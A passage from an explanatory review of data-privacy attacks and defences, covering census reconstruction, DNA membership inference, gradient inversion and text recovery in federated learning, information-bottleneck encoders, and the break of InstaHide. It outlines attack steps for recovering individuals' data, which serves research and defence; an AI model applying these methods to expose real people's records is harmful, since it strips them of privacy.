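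An outsider would find it harder to use these results. Abowd and colleagues used confidential responses to identify the people who differed from their neighbours, but an attacker would have to pick them out from the rebuilt records, some of which describe households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) notes that a real attacker could not verify whether the inferences were accurate or tell which individuals were vulnerable. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's responses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that aggregation failed to hide the records, but weaker evidence that this harmed anyone.

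For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added random noise to its statistics. On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered it to stop using such methods. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the order could reduce the data available for drawing electoral districts. The Association of Public Data Users, which opposes the order, explains in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the Bureau may now only withhold data or coarsen it, for example by rounding or aggregating. The 2010 experiment suggests that aggregation can protect people's privacy only if the Bureau also publishes much less detail about small areas. The annual results of the American Community Survey, a large household survey, are already delayed indefinitely.

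### One person in a large average of DNA

A single release can also expose someone if it contains enough numbers. To study a disease, geneticists compare how common several hundred thousand genetic variants are among patients and other people. The patients' frequencies are averages over the whole group, so researchers used to assume that these numbers hid each patient.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone who has a person's genetic profile can test whether that person is in the average. For variant j, let Yⱼ be its frequency in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most genes. Let Mⱼ be its frequency in the group, and Popⱼ its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test uses the difference between two distances:

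Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

This is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. With s variants, the test statistic is the average of the Dⱼ divided by its standard error:

T = mean(D) · √s / SD(D)

T should be close to 0 for someone outside the group and positive for a member, whose own DNA has shifted every Mⱼ slightly towards Yⱼ.

A simplified example shows why the number of variants matters so much. Suppose each Yⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, all the variants are independent, and the group has n = 1,000 members. Membership moves each Mⱼ towards the person's own value by 1/(2n), or 0.0005 on average. Chance differences between the other members move it by about 1/(2√n), or 0.016, in either direction. One variant therefore reveals almost nothing. But the shifts caused by membership all point towards the person's own values, so their total grows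 in proportion to s, while chance shifts partly cancel and their total grows only with √s. For a member, this gives

T ≈ √(s/n)

With 25,000 variants, T is about 5, which an outsider would exceed less than once in three million tries. With 500,000 variants, T is about 22. Variants that lie close together in the genome are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

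Homer and colleagues tested the method on eight laboratory mixtures, each containing DNA from 2 to more than 200 people. They could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA, which is like finding one person in an average taken over more than 1,000 people. The attacker needs the target's profile and a suitable reference population. If the reference population has a different ancestry from the group, outsiders who share the group's ancestry can be mistaken for members.

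Compression helps against this attack because it reduces s. For an average of 64 numbers over 1,000 users, the simplified formula gives T ≈ 0.25, so the attacker does little better than guessing. But repeated releases can undo this protection. If the service published a new average for the same users every day, and their vectors changed independently from day to day, T would reach 5 after 400 days, when 25,600 numbers had been released. The attacker would also need to know the target's vector for each day. Real user vectors change slowly, so each new average would add less evidence.

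### How gradients expose data

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data. Each client (a phone, hospital or company) computes an update from its own data and sends only that update to a server. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and sends the new version back to the clients.

In the simplest case, the update is a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on the client's data changes with that parameter. A model with 160 million parameters produces a gradient of 160 million numbers even when the data is one sentence, so the gradient isn't a short summary, and any protection must come mainly from mixing many inputs together.

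Without mixing, a gradient can give away its input exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, describe how this happens in a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every part of the input. A neuron with weights w and bias b computes

z = w·x + b

and passes z on if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Let c be the rate at which the error changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient is cx for the weights and c for the bias, so dividing one by the other gives x. For an image with pixel values 13 and 11 and c = 0.2, the client sends 2.6 and 2.2 for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. The server divides by 0.2 and gets 13 and 11.

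Clients usually compute the gradient on a batch of several inputs, which mixes them. The same division then gives

Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

where the sums run over the inputs that activate the neuron, meaning that they make z positive. This is an average with unequal weights that add up to 1, though some may be negative. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use this kind of constraint to improve reconstruction.

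But each neuron responds to a different subset of the batch and weights the inputs differently, so one gradient contains many different averages of the same inputs, much as the census tables do. If only one image activates a particular neuron, the division recovers that image exactly. Earlier attacks recovered only such images, about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker had chosen the model's parameters to help.

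Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi added a subtraction step. Once they recover an image, they compute its contribution to the gradient and remove it. A neuron that two images had activated may then have only one left, so they can recover that image too and repeat the step. They call this peeling. Without tampering with the model, it recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The method needs a fully connected first layer and the gradient of a single batch, so it doesn't apply directly to every federated system. But it shows that mixing 128 images in one update can leave almost all of them recoverable.

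### What secure aggregation changes

Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing individual updates. In a basic version, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds up all the updates, so the server learns only the sum.

For an attacker at the server, this has roughly the effect of a larger batch. If 50 clients each use 32 sentences, the server receives one gradient for 1,600 sentences instead of 50 gradients for 32 each. The protocol doesn't limit what the sum reveals. A dishonest server could request sums for the same model with and without Ben's phone, then subtract one from the other to isolate his phone's gradient, as with the two salary averages. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent membership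 inference, which is why developers typically combine it with differential privacy.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed in November 2026 that a client can recover other clients' text word for word from the average alone. The attacker takes part in training normally and then works through these steps:

1. The attacker compares the model before and after a round of training to work out the average gradient G. If there are c clients, the average for the others is (cG − G_own)/(c − 1), where G_own is the attacker's own gradient.
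2. In many models, the part of the gradient for the input vocabulary is zero for every token that nobody used. The attacker reads off which tokens appeared.
3. The attacker uses the shared model to assemble these tokens into candidate sentences, guided by other parts of the gradient.
4. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and checks whether the average contains it at a consistent strength.
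5. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and starts again with what is left.

The check in step 4 is a form of membership inference. Like Homer and colleagues' test, it compares one known contribution with an average over many numbers.

In one experiment, four clients each had 32 sentences from film reviews, with at most 16 tokens per sentence. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass and the other 49 only after subtracting those it had already found. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovery rates of up to 80.2 per cent for averages that include more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, the length of its internal vectors. Earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences in these tests.

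Spreading the same number of sentences over more clients made little difference. With 512 sentences of at most eight tokens, the attack recovered 43.2 per cent and 40.8 per cent in two arrangements, one of which had 16 times as many clients as the other. Protection came from the total amount of text in the average, and recovery fell towards zero as that amount grew further.

Long texts were also harder to recover. In a test with 32 texts from Enron emails, the attack recovered all of them when they were limited to 48 tokens or fewer, but far fewer when the limit was 96. At that limit, a third of the sentences it reported as genuine were wrong, so the perfect precision in the main experiments doesn't extend to longer texts.

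The attack works fully only on models with an internal design called parallel-residual. Shrikanth and colleagues tested three older open models of this kind, with 160 million to 6 billion parameters. A reduced version of the attack also recovered text from models with the more common sequential design, but it produced more false sentences.

Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because the attacker uses only the updated model that every client receives. Clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, did not change the number of sentences recovered. Adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tested.

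## Can an encoder be trained to discard private information?

Developers build most encoders to be useful, and any privacy is a side effect of lost detail. They can also train an encoder to keep the information a service needs and discard what is sensitive. In experiments, this works better than plain compression. It comes with a guarantee only in special cases, where the developer knows exactly how the sensitive and useful facts are related.

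Let X be a user's data, Y the fact the service wants to predict, S a sensitive fact about the user, and Z the summary. The encoder receives only X, so Z can reveal S or Y only through X.

### Two opposite goals

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed around 2000, is the search for a summary that reveals as little as possible about the data while still predicting Y:

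minimise I(X;Z) while keeping I(Y;Z) ≥ c

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, proposed a second problem, the privacy funnel, for hiding one particular sensitive fact:

minimise I(S;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) ≥ r

The constants c and r set how informative the summary must be. Makhdoumi and colleagues call the two problems opposites. The bottleneck makes I(X;Z) small while preserving information about one chosen variable, and the funnel keeps I(X;Z) large while removing information about one.

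The bottleneck still gives some privacy, because processing X cannot add information about S:

I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

This holds for every possible S, including traits the developer never thought of. If I(X;Z) is 0.1 bit, the summary reveals at most 0.1 bit on average about a user's religion, health or anything else. But I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) by the same argument, so the service also learns at most 0.1 bit about whatever it wants to predict.

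Makhdoumi and colleagues also proved that a small I(S;Z) limits what an attacker can gain. If every guess about S has a cost between −L and L, seeing the summary lowers the attacker's average cost by at most

2√2 · L · √I(S;Z)

with the information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because of the square root, the leakage has to be tiny before this bound is useful. To guarantee that an attacker's success rate rises by no more than one percentage point, I(S;Z) must be below a ten-thousandth of a bit.

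### When the useful fact is the sensitive one

Suppose a shop knows three things about each customer: whether they have diabetes, whether they own a dog and whether they live in a city. Assume that these facts are independent and each is true of half the customers, so X contains three bits. The shop wants to predict who will buy glucose test strips, and the buyers are exactly the customers with diabetes.

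With c set to one bit, the best bottleneck encoder outputs only the diabetes bit, which discards two thirds of the data but keeps the diagnosis. Accepting worse predictions doesn't change the problem, because Y and S are the same fact here, so every encoder reveals exactly as much about the diagnosis as about the purchase.

When r is two bits, the best funnel encoder outputs the dog and city bits. These bits reveal nothing about diabetes and don't help sell test strips.

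The amount of compression is therefore a poor predictor of what leaks. Makhdoumi and colleagues showed this on US census records from 1994, aiming to release age, gender and education while hiding age and income. Their algorithm starts with a separate category for each combination of values. It then repeatedly merges the two categories that, when combined, remove the most information about S, as long as I(X;Z) stays above r. They compared it with a version designed to preserve information about S. At the same I(X;Z), the two could leak quite different amounts, and a careless design might leak any amount in between.

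### How such encoders are trained

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for photographs or long texts, so developers train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus λ times an estimate of the leakage. A larger λ puts more weight on privacy. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) surveys the estimates in use, most of which belong to one of three families.

Variational methods replace I(X;Z) with a bound that a computer can calculate. One of these, CLUB, uses a model q of how likely each summary is for a given input, and averages

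log q(zᵢ|xᵢ) − log q(zⱼ|xᵢ)

over inputs i and randomly chosen other inputs j. The average is large when an input's own summary fits it much better than someone else's does, so reducing it makes different people's summaries harder to tell apart. It is only sure to be an upper bound on the leakage if q is accurate.

Adversarial training uses a simulated attacker, a second network trained to predict S or rebuild X from the summary. Training alternates between improving this attacker and changing the encoder so that the attacker does worse. If the attacker always gets a yes-or-no fact wrong, anyone can recover the fact by reversing its answers. Some methods, such as MaxEnt-ARL, therefore push the attacker's predictions towards maximum uncertainty.

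An attacker who gives the true value of S a probability of q(s|z) has an average loss of E[−log₂ q(s|z)], which is never below H(S|Z). It follows that

I(S;Z) ≥ H(S) − (the attacker's average loss)

Adversarial training reduces the leakage that a simulated attacker can detect, which is a lower bound on the true leakage. The two are equal only for the best possible attacker, so the true leakage can stay high if the simulated attacker is too weak.

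The third family penalises statistical dependence directly. NoPeek, for example, reduces the distance correlation between inputs and summaries, which is high when inputs that are far apart also have summaries that are far apart. Training this way needs no attacker. Deng and colleagues point out that none of these penalties by itself gives a provable limit on leakage.

### Results on images

Researchers mostly test these methods on split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers of a neural network on a photograph and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. The server, or anyone who intercepts the data, may try to rebuild the photograph.

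*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. It also proposes an extra training term that raises an estimate of H(X|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the image. The table gives the percentage of images the network classified correctly and the mean squared error of an attacker's reconstructions, where a higher error means more privacy. All the defences include the narrow layer.

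| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 0.0014 | 86.7 | 0.0011 |
| Narrow layer only | 90.9 | 0.0041 | 85.1 | 0.0025 |
| Distance correlation | 89.5 | 0.0082 | 83.4 | 0.0038 |
| Simulated attacker | 89.7 | 0.0240 | 79.6 | 0.0112 |
| Simulated attacker and noise | 87.8 | 0.0336 | 80.1 | 0.0155 |
| Same, with entropy term | 87.6 | 0.0355 | 80.3 | 0.0211 |

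On CIFAR-10, the narrow layer, which is plain compression, raised the typical error per pixel (the square root of the figures above) by only about 70 per cent. Adding a simulated attacker made the typical error four times as large as with no defence and lowered accuracy by about two points. The attack that produced these errors came from the same paper as the simulated-attacker defence, which might have favoured that defence, but a second attack based on an image generator gave similar errors.

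Accuracy fell more on FaceScrub, where the simulated attacker reduced it by seven points. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because facial features are closely tied to identity, which the network has to recognise. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that hiding the private label reduced accuracy more when the private and useful labels were more closely related.

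InfoDecom deletes the parts of an image that matter most to human eyes, trains the encoder with a bottleneck penalty, and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, the full method classified 73.3 per cent of images correctly with a reconstruction error of 0.0843 (on a different pixel scale from the table). Without the penalty, accuracy was 74.5 per cent and the error was 0.0835, so the penalty made almost no difference to privacy. Raising λ from 1 to 60 lowered accuracy by 16 points and increased the error by only 8 per cent. Deleting more of the image was far more effective. When Deng and colleagues kept 41 of every 64 frequency components instead of 54, the error rose by 78 per cent and accuracy fell by four points.

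The penalty may have done so little because it is the average squared distance between two users' summaries, which training can reduce by shrinking every summary. Shrinking them removes no information, because InfoDecom's rule for setting the noise then shrinks the noise in proportion.

### Stronger attackers

A defence can look effective because it was tested against a weak attack. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) checks for this in encoders that compress face images for radio transmission. The researchers measured how well an ordinary attacker could recover a private attribute, then repeated the test on the same encoders with a larger attacker trained for ten times as long. With the ordinary attacker, the leakage score was 56.4 per cent for an undefended encoder and 55.2 per cent for one trained with MaxEnt-ARL. With the larger attacker,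 the scores were 57.2 and 57.1 per cent, so nearly all the benefit of adversarial training had disappeared.

The score for the researchers' method fell from 55.2 to 53.5 per cent in the second test. A larger attacker that does worse has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental details of its training examples, and the researchers accept that overfitting explains part of the fall. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. On that basis, the method's lead over the undefended encoder was 2.0 points, not the 3.7 points reported for the larger attacker.

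Better image generators also help attackers. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) used stolen features to guide an image generator, as in the attack on scanned pages, but they used the public model Stable Diffusion instead of training their own. They report rebuilding photographs from deep layers of two widely used image encoders, even when NoPeek or DISCO, another trained defence, protected them. They tested only ten images from each of three collections.

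Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied a different threat, in which an attacker with a trained face classifier tries to produce a recognisable picture of someone in its training data. Some of the defences use the same kinds of penalty. MID limits mutual information, and BiDO penalises dependence between inputs and internal features. The standard attack uses fixed settings, so the researchers changed its loss function and multiplied its learning rate by ten. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a separate classifier recognised as the right person, for FaceScrub and CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs.

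| Defence | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, adapted attack | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 52.1 |

MID still gave real protection on FaceScrub, but on CelebA the classifier trained with it leaked more than the undefended one. The largest change was for NegLS, a defence that disrupts the signals the standard attack follows. The attack success rate against it on FaceScrub rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. Success rates also depended on the judge used to score the pictures. For one classifier, the same set of pictures scored 43.0 per cent with the usual judge and 90.1 per cent with a judge trained to rely on more visible features.

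Tests against limited attackers are still common. *DiffusedSplitFed* (November 2026), a defence for medical images, was tested against attackers that learned only from the first round of training, with no adaptive attacks over several rounds. The 2025 paper on entropy-based training assumes that nobody can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker. That assumption is reasonable for adversarial training, but differential privacy and the counting bound do cover unseen attackers.

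### A leak of 0.1 bit

Even an exact value of I(X;Z) can hide a serious leak, as it did for the program that published its whole secret number one time in eight. Suppose an encoder outputs a blank for almost everyone, but for one user in 10,000 it copies the whole record, which consists of 1,000 random bits. The average leakage is

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 bit

plus about 0.0015 bits for revealing who is in the exposed group. In a service with a million users, 100 people lose all their privacy. The average reconstruction error would also look excellent, because it would be nearly the same as if the encoder had output a blank for everyone.

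A penalty on average leakage does little to prevent unintended, milder versions of this encoder, which keep much more detail about a few unusual users than about everyone else.

### Why the leakage is hard to measure

Testers might miss this leak. If they try the encoder on 10,000 randomly chosen users, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them belongs to the exposed group, in which case they will measure no leakage.

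McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a more general limit. Take any method that uses N samples to produce a lower bound on mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever distribution the data has. Then, with a probability of at least 96 per cent, the method will report no more than

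2 ln N + 5 nats

With a million samples, the method would almost never return more than about 47 bits, even for an encoder that copied every user's 1,000-bit record in full.

The reason is that samples reveal little about how many different records are possible. A million users would almost certainly all have different records whether 150 trillion records were possible or vastly more. Numbering 150 trillion records takes only 47 bits, so a cautious estimate cannot be higher. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural estimator whose designers had claimed that it needed far fewer samples.

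In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) agree that no estimator works for all data, but show that neural estimates can be reliable if a few hidden factors explain the relationship between the two variables. In synthetic tests with 500-dimensional data, as few as 256 samples could be enough. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and flags the result as unreliable if the estimates drift. InfoNCE, another common estimator, cannot produce an estimate above the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128.

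These results are compatible because Abdelaleem and colleagues make an assumption that McAllester and Stratos do not. The assumption is reasonable for much scientific data but riskier in a privacy test, where the worst leaks may affect a few people in ways that a small set of common factors does not describe.

During training, Xia and colleagues could not calculate the entropy of their images, so they used a constant instead. Their estimate of H(X|Z) is therefore useful for ranking encoders, but not for measuring how many bits remain hidden.

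### The price of perfect privacy

A summary Z has perfect privacy for S if it is statistically independent of S, that is, if I(S;Z) = 0. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, August 2026) adds this requirement to the bottleneck. Its algorithm searches for the summary that best predicts Y among those that are independent of S and satisfy I(X;Z) ≤ R.

Their test case amounts to a shop with four equally common types of customer, whose chances of buying a product are 40, 20, 30 and 10 per cent. The first two types belong to one sensitive group and the last two to another. The best private summary merges type 1 with type 3, and type 2 with type 4. Each merged category contains equal numbers from both groups, so it reveals nothing about S. The chance of buying still differs between the categories, at 35 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. The customer's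 exact type carries 0.050 bits about the purchase and the summary carries 0.039, so perfect privacy loses 22 per cent of the useful information. The summary reveals one bit about the customer's type. If R is below one bit, the encoder has to add noise to the category, which makes the predictions worse.

A useful summary of this kind exists only if the mix of customers can change in a way that affects Y but not S. Here, replacing some type 2 customers with type 1 customers raises sales without changing the size of either group. In the diabetes example, any change in the number of buyers also changes the number of people with diabetes, so a perfectly private summary would be useless to the shop.

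The method also assumes that X, Y and S each take a limited number of values and that the developer knows their exact joint distribution. If type 1 were actually more common than type 2, the first merged category would contain more people from the first group, and the summary would leak S. A year of chat messages has far too many possible values to list, and the developer can only estimate the distribution. Zhong and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, though possibly not to the best solution. The proof assumes that every input has at least some minimum probability of producing each summary. The merged categories break this assumption because a type 1 customer is never assigned to the second category, so the algorithm can only approach them.

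Independence from S can also fail to protect S when the attacker has other information. If the shop with three facts per customer released only whether the diabetes and dog answers match, as in the bit-pair example, a neighbour who knew whether a customer had a dog could work out whether that customer had diabetes.

A series of releases can also reveal private information. In *Compressive Privacy for a Linear Dynamical System*, Song, Wang and Tay (2018) studied sensors that track changing quantities, some public and some private. Sending only the public quantities doesn't protect the private ones, because current public values can help predict future private values. For example, an insurer that receives only a car's speed and direction every second can trace its route from a known starting point. Song and colleagues therefore chose a compression that keeps the error in estimating the private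 quantities above a set level, both at the moment of release and for several steps afterward.

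## Why does compression without randomness fail differential privacy?

An encoder without randomness always gives the same summary for the same data. However short the summary is, the encoder can satisfy differential privacy only if it gives the same summary for all data, which makes the summary useless.

### The proof

Suppose an encoder f is not constant, so f(a) ≠ f(b) for some datasets a and b of the same size. We can turn a into b by replacing one person's data at a time. The summaries of a and b differ, so the summary must change at some step. Let x and y be the datasets just before and just after that step. They differ in one person's data, and f(x) ≠ f(y).

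Now take the event "the output equals f(x)". Its probability is 1 if the data is x and 0 if the data is y, so differential privacy requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

The factor e^ε multiplies a probability of zero, so δ must be at least 1 whatever the value of ε. A guarantee with δ = 1 is worthless, since every procedure satisfies it, including one that publishes all the data.

Even a one-bit summary can fail differential privacy. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients publishes a 1 if at least 500 of them have a certain illness and a 0 otherwise. If an attacker knows that exactly 499 of the patients other than Ann are ill, the bit reveals whether she is ill too. If only 300 of the others were ill, the bit would be 0 whether or not Ann was ill. But differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the first case is enough to violate it.

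Shrinking the output further can't fix this, because a summary shorter than one bit has only one possible value. Rounding has the same limitation. An average salary rounded to the nearest £1,000 usually stays the same when one person's pay changes, but in some datasets the average is so close to a rounding boundary that one person's pay can change the result. Coarser rounding makes such datasets rarer, but only a constant output eliminates them.

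Choosing the encoder at random doesn't help either if the attacker learns which one was chosen. If a service draws the weights of a random projection once and then publishes them, the projection is a fixed function for the attacker, and the proof applies to it.

### An attacker who knows less

Few real attackers know 999 other people's diagnoses. Grining and Klonowski (2016), in *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy*, argue that assuming an attacker knows this much is often too pessimistic, since publishing the exact average national income reveals nothing significant about a neighbour's pay. They keep the inequality from differential privacy but represent what the attacker doesn't know by treating the data as random.

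This can make the clinic's bit look very safe. Suppose the attacker knows nobody's diagnosis, and each patient is ill with probability one half, independently of the others. Ann's diagnosis affects the bit only if exactly 499 of the others are ill, which happens with probability 2.5 per cent. The bit is then 1 with probability 52.5 per cent if Ann is ill and 50 per cent if she is not. The inequality holds with ε = 0.052 and δ = 0, even though the clinic added no noise.

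The protection shrinks as the attacker learns more. If the attacker learns 900 of the other diagnoses, and 450 of those patients are ill, ε rises to 0.17. If the attacker learns all 999, and 499 are ill, the bit reveals Ann's diagnosis. The clinic can't prevent this by withdrawing the bit after publishing it. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about an attacker's knowledge "very brittle", partly because future releases can invalidate them.

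Several releases can also reveal together what each alone does not, as when two average salaries revealed Ben's pay. Differentially private releases don't fail this suddenly, because their combined ε is at most the sum of their individual values. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) points out that organisations holding data on the same people therefore don't need to coordinate. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) uses a random partition of the database to prove limits on how much several queries together leak to attackers with limited knowledge. These limits depend on how much the attacker knows.

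### Limits on any useful encoding

The proof above covers only encoders without randomness. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how well any encoder, random or not, can hide training records. In its test, the attacker names two records with the same label, such as two X-rays that show pneumonia. The data owner puts one of them in a dataset and releases the encoded dataset, and the attacker guesses which record it contains.

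The first result covers encoding a whole dataset of n records. If a model trained on the encoded data is right at least 51 per cent of the time, some attacker has an advantage of at least about 1/(3n). The result assumes that the system can learn a yes-or-no rule and its opposite, and that there is a second, different rule, with each rule giving "yes" for half of all records. It also assumes that the encoder learns which rule applies from the data alone, since otherwise it could ignore the records and output the rule itself.

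The proof starts with a dataset labelled by the first rule and another labelled by its opposite. An attacker can almost always tell their encodings apart by training a model on the released data and checking which rule it follows. Replacing one record at a time turns the first dataset into the second in 3n steps. The intermediate datasets pass through records on which the first and second rules agree, then records on which they disagree, so that the datasets before and after each step fit a common rule. Over the 3n steps, the probability that the attacker answers "first rule" falls by almost 1, so at least one step must lower it by about 1/(3n).

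With 50,000 records, this advantage is one in 150,000. Encryption has to keep an attacker's advantage far below that, so the result means no useful encoding can hide records as thoroughly as encryption does. It doesn't rule out differential privacy with ordinary parameters. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, differential privacy allows an advantage of up to 5 per cent, about 7,500 times as large. The theorem would contradict a guarantee only if ε were below about 1/75,000. Carlini and colleagues mention that adding differentially private noise to the records is an encoding that still allows training, though possibly with some loss of accuracy.

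In the second result, the attacker has a much larger advantage, but under stricter conditions. The encoder must handle records separately from their labels, and the attacker gets the encoding of a single record. Models trained on the encodings must also be able to answer many unrelated questions about an encoded record.

Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with the answer "yes" for half of all records, and the models answer each one correctly for 90 per cent of encoded records. The attacker puts all 100 questions to the encoding and compares the answers with the true ones for a candidate record. On average, 90 answers match if it is the right record and about 50 if it is the wrong one. The theorem guarantees an advantage of at least

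0.99 − r/γ

where r is the models' error rate on encoded records. The other number, γ, is a share of the questions. For any fixed list of answers, a random record must differ from the list on at least that share, with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For 100 independent questions γ is 0.38, so the guaranteed advantage is 0.73. With δ = 0, that rules out any ε below about 1.8.

This argument fails if the encoder serves only one task. Such an encoder could replace each record with its label, which gives perfect accuracy and makes two records with the same label impossible to tell apart. For a single task, Carlini and colleagues have a separate theorem that either an attacker can distinguish the encoded records or someone can use the encodings to build an almost perfect classifier. If all encodings from one class look alike, the model's mistakes can't depend on the particular record, so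 encoding the same record many times and taking a majority vote removes nearly all the mistakes. If no classifier can reach 95 per cent accuracy on a task and the model is right for 80 per cent of encoded records, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.25.

None of this applies to encoders that use a secret key, as *PEOPL* (2023) points out in defence of such schemes. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021) also accepts this, but notes that the same attacks work against a keyed encoder if the attacker can get other records of their choice encoded with the same key.

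Some later papers cite these results as proving more than they do. Hwang and colleagues write that "any meaningfully strong DP guarantee is incompatible with utility" in instance encoding. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) cites the same work for the view that the indistinguishability differential privacy requires "significantly damages" usefulness.

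They are right about summaries, such as the chat service's 64 numbers, that are used to predict something about one person. If half of all people have some trait, a prediction of that trait from a summary with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 can be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time. The claim is too strong for training and statistics, where the noise in individual records averages out. The coin-flip survey encodes each person's answer separately with ε of about 1.1, but with 10,000 people, the estimated percentage of "yes" answers has a standard error of at most one percentage point.

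### How attackers broke InstaHide

The failure of InstaHide, which won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, is a warning that adding randomness to a many-to-one encoder doesn't necessarily make it private. Hospitals, for example, could use it to encode images before sending them elsewhere to train a model. In its strongest version, each encoding combines two private images, x₁ and x₂, with four public ones, p₁ to p₄:

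e = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂ + λ₅p₃ + λ₆p₄)

The weights λ are random and add up to 1. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and σ is a list of random signs, one for each pixel, so about half of the pixels change sign. The owner mixes the labels of the private images with the same weights and publishes the mixed labels too. A mixed label might be 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck".

An encoding is as large as the original image, so any protection has to come from the mixing and the random signs. Many different sets of images could have produced the same encoding. The designers argued that an attacker would have to search combinations of public images, and that this work would grow exponentially with the number of images in each mixture.

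To test this, they published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Each encoding contained two private images, so each private image appeared in about 100 encodings. Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge without searching through combinations.

They first removed the random signs by taking the absolute value of every pixel. This leaves the size of each mixed value, which the signs did not hide.

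Next, they identified which encodings shared a private image. They made their own encodings from other images and trained a neural network to recognise pairs that shared an image. It classified 91 per cent of pairs correctly in a separate test. They ran it on every pair in the challenge and sorted the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96 per cent of the time. They used it to assign every encoding to exactly two groups.

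The published labels then gave them the weights, apart from some guesswork when both private images had the same label. For each pixel position, they now had 5,000 equations for 100 unknown values, each of the form

|e| = |λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + public part|

The attackers treated the public part of each InstaHide encoding as random noise and used gradient descent to find the private images that minimized the remaining noise. The noise prevented an exact reconstruction, but they recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 private images in under an hour. They compared these with the originals, which they had obtained through a separate attack on the random number generator in InstaHide's code.

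The designers had also argued that mixing more images into each encoding would increase security. Carlini and colleagues found that it helped their attack, which they say would still work with more than 100 images per encoding. The attack treats the sum of the public images in an encoding as random noise. The sum of a few public images can contain recognisable shapes, but the sum of many behaves more like noise, and the average of a very large number is nearly the same picture each time. Mixing in more images also reduces the weights of the private images, but it makes the encodings less useful, and accuracy fell in the designers' own tests as they added images.

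Releasing only one encoding of each image stops attackers from comparing encodings, but it isn't safe if they know the public images. In a test with three public images in each mixture, Carlini and colleagues trained a network to restore the missing signs. They then looked for the public image most similar to the mixture, subtracted it and repeated the search. They identified all three public images for 69 of 100 encodings, and at least two for 85. When the network restored the signs correctly and the search found all three public images, the remainder was a near-perfect copy of the private image.

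### Does dataset condensation give privacy for free?

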